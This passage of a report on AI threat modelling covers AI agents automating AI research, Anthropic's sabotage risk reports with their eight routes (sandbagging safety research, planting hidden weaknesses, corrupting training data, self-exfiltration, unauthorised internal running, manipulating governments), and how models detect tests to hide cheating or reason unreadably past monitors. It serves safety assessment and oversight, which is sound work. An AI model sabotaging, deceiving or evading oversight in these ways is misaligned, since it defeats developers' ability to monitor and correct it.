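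### AI systems that develop AI

A model could also do great harm without leaving the company, because developers increasingly use AI agents to build the next generation of models. Clymer and colleagues report what 20 experts from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed on at a two-day workshop on this risk. They set two thresholds, each with its own threat models.

AI agents reach the first threshold when they automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. The workshop defines this as the point when the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. For example, a lab that would work 40% more slowly without half of these employees and 45% more slowly without its agents has crossed the threshold, even though it still employs everyone. Someone has to estimate both numbers,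 because no lab will remove half its staff or all its agents to measure the effect.

The workshop considered two kinds of harm. In the first, agents with misaligned goals sabotage safety work, for example by falsifying an experiment, corrupting the data used to train later models, or failing to report another model's bad behaviour. In the second, agents use the company's computing power for dangerous, unapproved purposes. A rogue employee could also direct agents to do either.

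Clymer and colleagues suggest three indicators for the first threshold:

- how much code AI agents write on their own;
- how far they can do tasks that would take human researchers a long time, such as weeks;
- how helpful the technical staff find them.

All three are about what agents can do and how much people rely on them, not whether the agents would sabotage anything. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend oversight and security that hold up even against agents that try to subvert them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

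The second threshold is potentially higher, and AI may never reach it. AI agents would have to be able to improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, under these conditions:

| Part of the definition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Rapidly | For example, within one year |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people |
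| Little compute | Less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time |
| Little human assistance | At most a handful of people with generic technical skills |

"Little compute" understates the requirement, because very few organisations could afford even one frontier training run, let alone the equivalent of 99. A developer could therefore cross this threshold with a model that a small group of thieves could not improve in the same way. A threat modeller worried about theft needs a separate estimate of what the thieves could do with the computers they have.

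The workshop described two ways such rapid improvement might happen. Agents might find better algorithms, which would make them better at finding more. Or they might generate training data, learn from it, and then generate better data. Clymer and colleagues call both speculative. If either works, safety measures and governments may not keep up, and a stolen or escaped model could keep becoming more dangerous.

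They suggest the same three indicators as before, plus the pace of improvement in algorithms, controlled trials of how much AI agents help employees, and the rate of progress on tests of dangerous capabilities. They don't propose a specific metric, explaining that a developer can see when improvement has levelled off but may not be able to tell whether a gentle upward trend will continue.

They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", which is a serious limitation for anyone who needs to know when to act. They also say that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a developer that waited for clear evidence of either threshold would probably start too late.

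### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more of this kind of threat modelling than most developers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had mainly dealt with serious misuse by people, but in October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on what its models might do by themselves. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent review by METR alongside it.

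In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, and excludes scenarios in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. The news site SOFX lists the eight routes in the report, which in plain terms are:

1. doing slightly worse work across a lot of safety research;
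2. sabotaging particular pieces of critical code;
3. planting hidden weaknesses that would help future misaligned models;
4. corrupting training data;
5. copying itself to outside servers;
6. running inside the company without permission for a long time;
7. sabotaging research at other AI developers;
8. manipulating decisions in governments.

Anthropic can presumably watch the first six items on the list more closely than the last two, which happen inside other organisations. Its February 2026 Risk Report also has a section on "other pathways". The report separately assesses versions of Anthropic's models that refuse less or are meant for government use, which makes sense because a model trained differently may behave differently.

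According to SOFX, much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from the model's similarity to earlier models that had been widely used without showing signs of harmful intentions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reviews experience with previous models, the monitoring of training, and the risk that training had taught the model to do well on the safety tests themselves. It also covers abilities that sabotage would require, such as keeping secrets, reasoning in ways that people can't read, and acting carefully and decisively. Most of this evidence applies to several routes at once.

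Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), which saw an unredacted version of the assessment, agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It wrote that its confidence came partly from the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That last piece of evidence has two problems. It arrives after the release, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release the model. And how much it proves depends on how visible the harm would be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is disposed to sabotage, and that a model with this disposition would cause a visible incident within weeks 90% of the time. After a few quiet weeks, the chance falls to

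(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

But if the sabotage consists of slightly worse safety research, it might cause a visible incident only 5% of the time. Then the same quiet weeks reduce the chance only to

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5%.

So a quiet period is good evidence against noisy sabotage and almost none against the first route on Anthropic's list.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's work on automated research, which the February Risk Report treats as a separate threat model. Anthropic again rated the catastrophic risk as very low. METR's 2026 review found that the argument didn't adequately support that conclusion, and noted significant problems with its analytical rigour. Readers therefore can't tell from Anthropic's argument whether the risk was low, though METR's objection doesn't show that it was high.

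### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating in August 2026, after almost a year at "very low":

| Date | What the rating covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
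| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Risk report across Anthropic's models | Low |

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. A few weeks later, Anthropic raised its assessment of AI risk in a company-wide report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

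The same report assessed "Model 2", which Anthropic used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release. Anthropic's risk reports cover such internal models as well as released ones. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability.

It is hard to know how much the risk rose, because moving from "very low" to "low" could mean that it doubled or increased a hundredfold. The words are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the main text said "very low". A range of probabilities could be criticised as falsely precise, but it would at least let readers compare one report with the next.

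The August report also could have had more outside scrutiny. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so, and thinks it should at least do so next time. He also points out that the report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, and that a month is now a long time.

### Inability and disposition

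Developers can argue that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it lacks the ability or can't get past its safeguards. They can also argue that it wouldn't try. METR's assessment of rogue deployments in early 2026 relied mostly on the first argument, while Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 relied heavily on the second.

Some people think inability is the only reliable basis for concluding that a model is safe. Testers can give a model a hard task, help it as much as possible and see whether it fails, without knowing anything about its goals. They do need to be sure that they have drawn out its full ability and that it isn't deliberately underperforming. If those conditions hold, a clear failure is strong evidence that the model can't do the task.

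This argument only works for a limited time, because each new model can do more and eventually one passes the test. Even before a model becomes dangerous, the tests may become too easy to show how close it is to being dangerous. This had begun to happen at Anthropic by August 2026. Stronger safeguards can make the argument hold for longer, but they have to improve as fast as the models do.

People who rely on an AI system's disposition can reply that any useful worker is able to do harm. Banks hire cashiers who could steal, and they manage the risk by checking references, watching how cashiers behave, and limiting how much cash they handle. If AI agents do most of a company's research, their developer will eventually have to know something about what those agents are inclined to do.

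A good track record is weaker evidence of safety when the models keep changing. For each release, it may be reasonable to argue that the new model resembles the last one, which caused no trouble, but this argument can still fail over ten releases because small differences add up. Abilities are also improving faster than alignment techniques, as thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8*, so the risk keeps rising even while nothing goes wrong. He considers the absence of a disaster only modest evidence against this rising risk.

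The deeper weakness is that evidence about a model's disposition depends on a claim about what the model can't do. Good behaviour in tests shows what a model is inclined to do only if the model can't tell that it is being tested, or can't keep up an act. Written reasoning is good evidence only if the model can't do the important thinking outside it. Secret keeping and unreadable reasoning matter so much in the assessment of Mythos Preview because the same clean test results become less informative as those abilities grow.

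Critics of relying on a model's disposition therefore seem right that evidence of inability is firmer today, but the argument from inability will fail first for the most capable models. Better ways of examining a model's internals might eventually make claims about its disposition firmer. Until then, a developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm by some route should not keep the same rating for that route merely because the model still behaves well in tests.

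A threat modeller can show this by noting next to each route whether the case for safety depends on "could", "would" or "allowed", and which result would overturn it. If all eight of Anthropic's routes depended on "would", for example, a single mistake about the model's disposition could open all of them at once.

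## Choosing early-warning indicators

It helps to know which result would overturn the argument that AI won't cause a catastrophe by a particular route, but only if someone sees that result in time to act. People have disagreed for years about whether advanced AI will produce any such warning.

### The fire alarm dispute

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will never be a warning that everyone accepts. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate more because they fear looking foolish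 than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without embarrassment, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door.

For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can, he expects warning signs, but none that settles the question, because someone can always explain a sign away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Experts can misread the signs too. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

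The usual reply is that people can agree on specific signs beforehand. Readers of the essay suggested asking AI researchers what they would treat as a fire alarm and how much warning it would give. Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. An organisation could likewise practise its response to a chosen sign, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

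Agreeing on a warning sign reduces the embarrassment, but it doesn't guarantee enough time to respond. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", advances that would show AGI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that if AGI follows soon after these advances, people should start worrying much sooner.

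Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks meant to stay hard for years. No single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

But Yudkowsky's argument is about AGI in general, and nobody can test whether AGI is ten years away. Threat modellers ask narrower questions that evaluators can test, such as whether a model can persuade bank customers to reveal their one-time codes. People will still argue about the result, so those who would have to act on it should decide beforehand what each possible result would mean.

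### Finding canaries in a causal map

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose early-warning indicators. They point out that expert surveys produce dates for future advances but don't show why the experts disagree or what to watch for. Projects that track AI progress collect many measurements without working out which ones matter most.

In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts list the milestones on the way to some event, work out which milestones depend on which others, and pick out as "canaries" those that many others depend on. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) describes an earlier version, in which the experts work together to map the dependencies. The method assumes that abilities tend to arrive in sequence and that some of them unlock many others. Their examples include stochastic gradient descent, a way of training a model through many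 small corrections, which arguably contributed to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

Suppose the event is an AI agent extorting money from a company without human help. The experts might list five milestones: getting into a network, working on one task for several days, spreading through the network unnoticed, finding the systems the company can't do without, and negotiating a ransom. If they decide that the last three require the ability to work on one task for several days, they would choose that ability as the canary.

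The map could be wrong, however. Perhaps a series of agents could each work for an hour and leave notes for the next one, which would open the route before the canary gave any warning. Analysts should therefore check every arrow on the map for another way to reach the later milestone, just as they would decide when drawing a fault tree whether an event requires all of its causes (AND) or any one of them (OR). The map also shows the order of the milestones but not the time between them, so the canary might give two years' warning or two weeks'.

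Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. They illustrate it with two examples, harm to democracy from language models and progress towards machines that match people at every task, but these can't show whether the canaries would give a useful warning.

A canary is also different from a bottleneck. The ability to work for several days would help an AI along many routes to catastrophe, so a change in that ability is a good reason to examine all of them more closely. To tell whether one particular route is becoming feasible, a team needs to measure that route's bottleneck.

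### Five tests of a good indicator

The bank thief's bottleneck is getting the customer's one-time code. A good indicator for that route should measure a named step, change early, allow repeated measurement, be hard to game, and lead to a decision.

A test of email writing measures the wrong step. For the right step, a team can measure either how often it succeeds or how many resources it takes. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks. They counted any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck, and measured how much AI reduces the resources that step needs. A thief who now needs 20 phone calls to get a code instead of 100 has become more dangerous, even though most calls still fail.

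How early an indicator moves depends partly on how evaluators score it. Suppose the thief gets the code only if ten exchanges with the customer all go well. A model that handles each exchange correctly 50% of the time gets the code about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per exchange it succeeds 2.8% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time. Evaluators who record only whether the model got the code will see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, but if they score each exchange they will see steady progress. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which some apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities became smooth improvements when researchers used a finer score.

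Evaluators also need to be able to repeat the measurement on each new model, which is difficult if scores soon reach the top of the scale. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguished them. When evaluators replace a test, they should run some older models on the new one. METR did this in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), re-estimating the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error, which is some evidence that the trend didn't depend on one particular set of tasks.

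Gaming a test usually means inflating the score. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. On tests of dangerous abilities, however, a developer may prefer a low score, since a high one could delay a release or require expensive safeguards. Keeping the test questions secret helps against inflated scores, but it doesn't stop a developer from making only a half-hearted attempt to draw out its model's abilities. Someone outside the company should therefore repeat the most important tests.

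Finally, someone has to be ready to make a decision when the indicator changes. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The two recommendations are compatible if people have to reconsider a decision when the trigger is reached but are free to decide either way.

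These requirements partly conflict. Indicators that change early are usually further from the harm, so they give more false alarms. A key risk indicator can be useful in a risk estimate without changing early, so a team may need different measurements for its estimates and its warnings.

### Abilities

Indicators fall into five groups: what models can do, how they behave, how much AI research they carry out, how people misuse them, and which smaller incidents have already happened.

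The best-known indicator of ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and that people then do the tasks to establish how long they take. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

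chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at a 16-hour task half the time, at a 4-hour task 80% of the time and at a 48-hour task 25% of the time. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of only four. For a route on which one success is enough and failures go unnoticed, the 50% figure may be too cautious a measure of danger. On a route where any failure would alert somebody, even the 80% figure may overstate it.

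In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. To locate the 50% point, evaluators need tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of failures.

METR's estimates have therefore become less precise just as the values have become most interesting. The rate of growth is also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, while the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives about 3.5 months for recent models and warns that the faster rate might be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks. Going from two hours to 16 takes three doublings, so a team that expected 21 months of warning might get less than 11.

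The time horizon is probably best treated as an early warning for many routes to catastrophe. Because it is measured on software tasks, it gives little information about a bottleneck in a biology laboratory.

### Behaviour

Evaluators can count how often a model cheats on tests and how often it recognises that it is being tested. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that it was exploring ways to assess whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions, as well as whether they could. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR also reported on cheating.

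Evaluators have to read the cheating rate together with the rate at which the model recognises tests. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and never cheats on the ones it does. If it recognises none of them, evaluators will record a cheating rate of 20%. If a later version behaves the same way but recognises half the tests, they will record 10% and may conclude that training has made it more honest, even though it would cheat as often as before in real use.

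Test awareness is harder to measure than cheating. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. That figure is now a year old, and it includes only the suspicions the model put into words. A lower figure for a later model could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions its suspicions less often.

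Measuring what a model can do without writing out its reasoning is one way to judge how much it might leave unwritten. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning) measured this on 43 benchmarks. Models like GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Three minutes is short compared with 16 hours, which suggests that models still need written reasoning for long, complicated plans, but it is long enough for a model to notice that a task looks like a test. Growth in this horizon would be a useful warning sign, because the longer it gets, the less a monitor can learn by reading a model's reasoning.

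### AI systems doing AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. This indicator has changed the fastest of the five examples here, and it measures something close to the first step of a route to catastrophe. But Anthropic chose the definition and used its own models to make the ratings, so part of the increase could come from overly generous ratings or a gradual change in what counts as leading.

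Asking staff to assess themselves would not necessarily be better. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how helpful AI is now, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's impressions of their own speed.

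A rise in the index also doesn't mean that progress has accelerated by the same amount. Research may be getting harder, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so companies might need more automation just to keep their current pace. The index would be more informative if tracked alongside a measure of results, such as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

### Misuse and precursors

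Threat-intelligence reports describe how attackers have used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up results, so the attackers had to check them.

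The most useful details for a threat modeller are which steps AI handled and where it still needed help. If a later report described a similar campaign in which the attackers no longer had to check the AI's results, human checking would no longer be a bottleneck. But such reports come out after the attack, and a company can report only on the customers it catches. It can't see an attacker who runs an openly available model on private computers. An increase in reported cases might also come from better detection rather than more attacks.

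Precursors are smaller events that involve some of the same steps as a catastrophe, so they can show that those steps work in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports, contains more than a thousand incidents. That total is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much AI was used over the same period. If agents cause 10 incidents in a million tasks one year and 30 in ten million tasks the next, the number of incidents has tripled but the rate has fallen by 70%. A threat modeller needs both numbers, because the total matters for harm and the rate helps show whether the agents are becoming more reliable.

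Near misses are the most valuable records and the most likely to be missing, because a company can often fix the problem without anyone outside noticing. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but under this requirement, theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of the model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

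A lack of incidents can also be informative. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks, although a limit based on past years is weaker evidence about attackers with newer models.

| Family | Example | Latest value given here | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours (May 2026) | METR | Too few long tasks to measure the best models |
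| Behaviour | Suspicions of being tested | About 13% of audit conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Developers and evaluators | Misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down |
| AI doing AI research | Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic's own models make the ratings |
| Use in the world | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | About 30 targets (November 2025) | AI developers and security firms | Covers only the attackers someone catches |
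| Precursors | AI Incident Database | More than 1,000 incidents | The public | Leaves out most near misses and the amount of AI use |

### From a route to an indicator

One example of a route to catastrophe comes from the workshop on automated AI research that Clymer and colleagues describe. AI agents take over most of a developer's research, and new abilities start to arrive faster. Safeguards and governments fall behind, which they call "adaptation lag". The company then starts using a model internally that can help with a catastrophic cyberattack before anyone has tested the safeguards against it, and a thief, a rogue employee or the model itself exploits the gap.

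To find the bottleneck in the first part of this route, suppose a typical experiment takes ten days. Writing and running the code takes six, and people spend the other four checking the results and deciding what to try next. If agents reduce the six days to one, an experiment takes five days and research goes twice as fast. The human work is now the bottleneck, because even if the code took no time, an experiment would still take four days and research would go only 2.5 times as fast as it did originally. If the human work also falls, from four days to half a day, an experiment takes a day and a half and research goes nearly seven times as fast as it did originally.

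The number of hours people spend on each completed experiment would be a better indicator at this stage than the share of code that agents write. Those hours should start to fall before the new abilities appear. The share of code would already be high before the large acceleration began, and it could stay almost constant while the human time per experiment fell from four days to half a day.

Human hours may fall because the agents have become more reliable or because the staff have stopped checking them properly. To tell which, the company could pick approved experiments at random each month and have someone recheck them thoroughly. If human hours fall and the number of errors stays low, research is probably speeding up. More errors would suggest that oversight is failing, which is a different route to catastrophe and needs a different response.

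The team also needs an indicator for the safeguards. The team could record how many days pass between the first internal use of a new model and the end of its safety tests. If testing takes 40 days, the company can keep up with a new model every 60 days, but a backlog will grow if models start to arrive every 30 days, even though the testers work as fast as before.

The developer holds all of this information in its project records, code histories and agent logs, but outsiders have much less of it. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US and UK government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. California has since required summaries of the risk from internal use, but not these numbers. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could interview or survey technical staff. That would help, though after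 METR's trial it would be better to ask staff for records of their hours than for their impressions.

### What is missing from monitoring

The RAND review found that the field has no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in ability. Language models drafted most of the review, with researchers directing, checking and revising the text, so its details warrant more caution than usual. The finding is still easy to believe, because the values in the table above range from a few weeks to a year old and each measures a different thing.

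Sarma and colleagues want frontier developers to track how many experiments their agents run and for how long, how much of the code the agents write, how often the agents make errors, and what kinds of research problems people give them. Developers would record these in standard formats so that they could later share the figures, or summaries, with regulators without revealing trade secrets. Researchers still need to decide which few indicators to report and in how much detail. Sarma and colleagues also propose a public dashboard that combines these figures with developers' test results for dangerous abilities and, where possible, data on how widely people use autonomous agents in critical work.

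They argue that if AI could transform society by the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and monitoring should look more like quantitative finance, with analysts combining many imperfect signals as they arrive. Their own review shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Early in 2026 they listed FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the tests on which models remained well below experts. By September, according to the news site QbitAI, Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated.

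Competition makes it hard for any company to be the first to share its measurements. A developer that reported a sharp fall in human checking might attract regulators' attention and bad publicity, while a rival that had never measured it would have nothing to report. Sarma and colleagues therefore think companies may need to agree on common measurements, or governments may need to arrange for companies to share them.

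## Setting alert levels and tying a response to each

Once a team has chosen an indicator, it has to decide what value should trigger an alert. The alert has to come before a model reaches the danger threshold, because safeguards take time to build and should already be working by then. The alert level therefore has to allow for how much AI models will improve while the developer prepares.

### Working out the alert level

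If ability doubles at a steady rate, the team can use this formula:

alert level = danger threshold × 2^(−(preparation time + testing interval) ÷ doubling time)

In a hypothetical case, a developer judges that AI agents could enable a catastrophic cyberattack once they can do tasks that take a human expert 32 hours. The safeguards will take six months to build and evaluators test every two months, so up to eight months could pass between agents reaching the alert level and the safeguards being ready. If the length of task agents can do doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the developer sets the alert level at 32 ÷ 4 = 8 hours.

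The testing interval matters because a model can pass the alert level just after a test. Suppose evaluators measure 7.9 hours, just below the alert level. At the next test the figure is 11.2 hours, which triggers the alert. Six months later the figure is 31.6 hours, and the safeguards are ready just in time.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's estimates of it range from about three to seven months. The last two columns give the shortest warning the developer could get, assuming it has to wait two months for the next test.

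| Doubling time the team assumes | Alert level | Shortest warning if ability really doubles every 3 months | Shortest warning if it really doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 5 hours | 6 months | About 17 months |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 4 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | About 14.5 hours | About 6 weeks | 6 months |

For a catastrophic harm, it is usually better to assume the fastest rate of progress that the evidence reasonably supports. A team that wrongly assumes slow progress could have six weeks to do six months of work, while the opposite mistake means building safeguards almost a year too early, which costs money and may make people take the next alarm less seriously.

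Testers also fail to draw out everything a model can do. Suppose a model that manages 8-hour tasks in the laboratory could manage 16-hour tasks with better tools. When the test result reaches 8 hours, the danger threshold is only four months away, and a two-month wait for the test could leave two months to prepare. The team can correct for this by multiplying the alert level by the share of a model's ability that testers draw out. Here the share is half, so the alert level falls from 8 hours to 4. Nobody knows the share exactly, but a team can estimate it from how much older models' results improved after release, as people found better ways to use them.

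Some safeguards take too long to build for an alarm to help. Clymer and colleagues allow two years or more for most of their safety practices. With that lead time and the other figures unchanged, the alert level in the example would be at most about 21 minutes, which the best models passed long ago. A developer that needs such a safeguard has to start building it without waiting for a warning.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but capability jumps with each new model. If each model can handle tasks five times as long as the last, results can go from 7 hours to 35 without landing between the alert level and the danger threshold. Testing unfinished versions during training makes such a jump more likely to be noticed.

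Percentage scores are harder to use because they can't keep doubling. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on capture-the-flag contests, a kind of hacking puzzle, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. A team that had set its alert level at 50% and tested every three months would have seen the score go from well below that level to well above it between one test and the next.

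### If-then commitments

A warning sign is of little use if people start debating the response only after it appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if an AI model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", under which the developer delays its work if they aren't. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a promise, since it requires little if no model gains the ability.

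Karnofsky calls the ability in the "if" part of an if-then commitment a tripwire capability. One of his examples is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A tripwire capability is closer to a danger threshold than to the early warning its name suggests, because the safeguards should be ready when a model acquires it. So a developer also needs an alert level below the tripwire.

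The "then" part needs a standard too. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold. Developers first ask whether a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it could, they ask whether the safeguards they have added make it acceptable to deploy the model or continue training it. Stelling and colleagues want numbers or other measurable conditions for both. In the bank theft example, a developer might promise that if a model obtains the customer's one-time code in 30% of tests, the developer will pause unless its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to use the model that way.

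Published policies are much less definite. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve, most of which describe dangerous levels of capability and the use of evaluations to check for them. But all twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without a measurable condition. A company that copied the best provision from each competitor would score only 39% on the review's section on thresholds, the lowest such figure for any part of risk management.

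Companies have some reason to be vague, since nobody in 2023 could have specified the right security for a model built in 2026. However, if a company decides afterwards both whether a model has reached an alert level and what response that level requires, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's policy has included an early alarm since 2024, when the company planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level (Google DeepMind, 2024). The latest version of the policy listed on its website in July 2026 was 3.1, published in April 2026 as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

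Google calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities that would be enough to cause that harm. There are critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

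That definition covers the testing interval but not the time needed to prepare. In the invented example, allowing only for the two months between tests would put the alert level at 22.6 hours instead of 8. A model just below 22.6 hours at one test could reach the danger threshold by the next, leaving no time to prepare. Google does mention a "safety buffer", and testing more often or changing the alert thresholds if progress makes it too small. The real thresholds may well leave time to prepare, but Google hasn't published a length of time that an outsider could check.

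An early alarm matters especially for Google's critical level on accelerating AI research, because a model reaches that level only after people have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, consulting experts as needed. Most plans will focus on safeguards against misuse and theft. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but it is also the easiest way to avoid responding to an alert. The company should record why it moved a threshold, and somebody who isn't responsible for the release should approve the change.

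At least two Gemini models reached alert thresholds in 2025, according to Google's reports on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyber case shows how an alert level should work, because Google began the extra effort while it still judged the model to be below the critical level.

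Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels", which differ from alert thresholds in that they mark lesser dangers in their own right. One covers models that could help cause significant but not severe harm with weapons of mass destruction. Another covers models able to understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. Models that reach the latter level get periodic assessments that cover high-risk uses both inside and outside the company.

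*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The policy on pausing has always left room for judgement too. Under the 2024 version, if safeguards weren't ready in time, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other measures such as running more precise tests.

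### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework has two levels and no separate alert level. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

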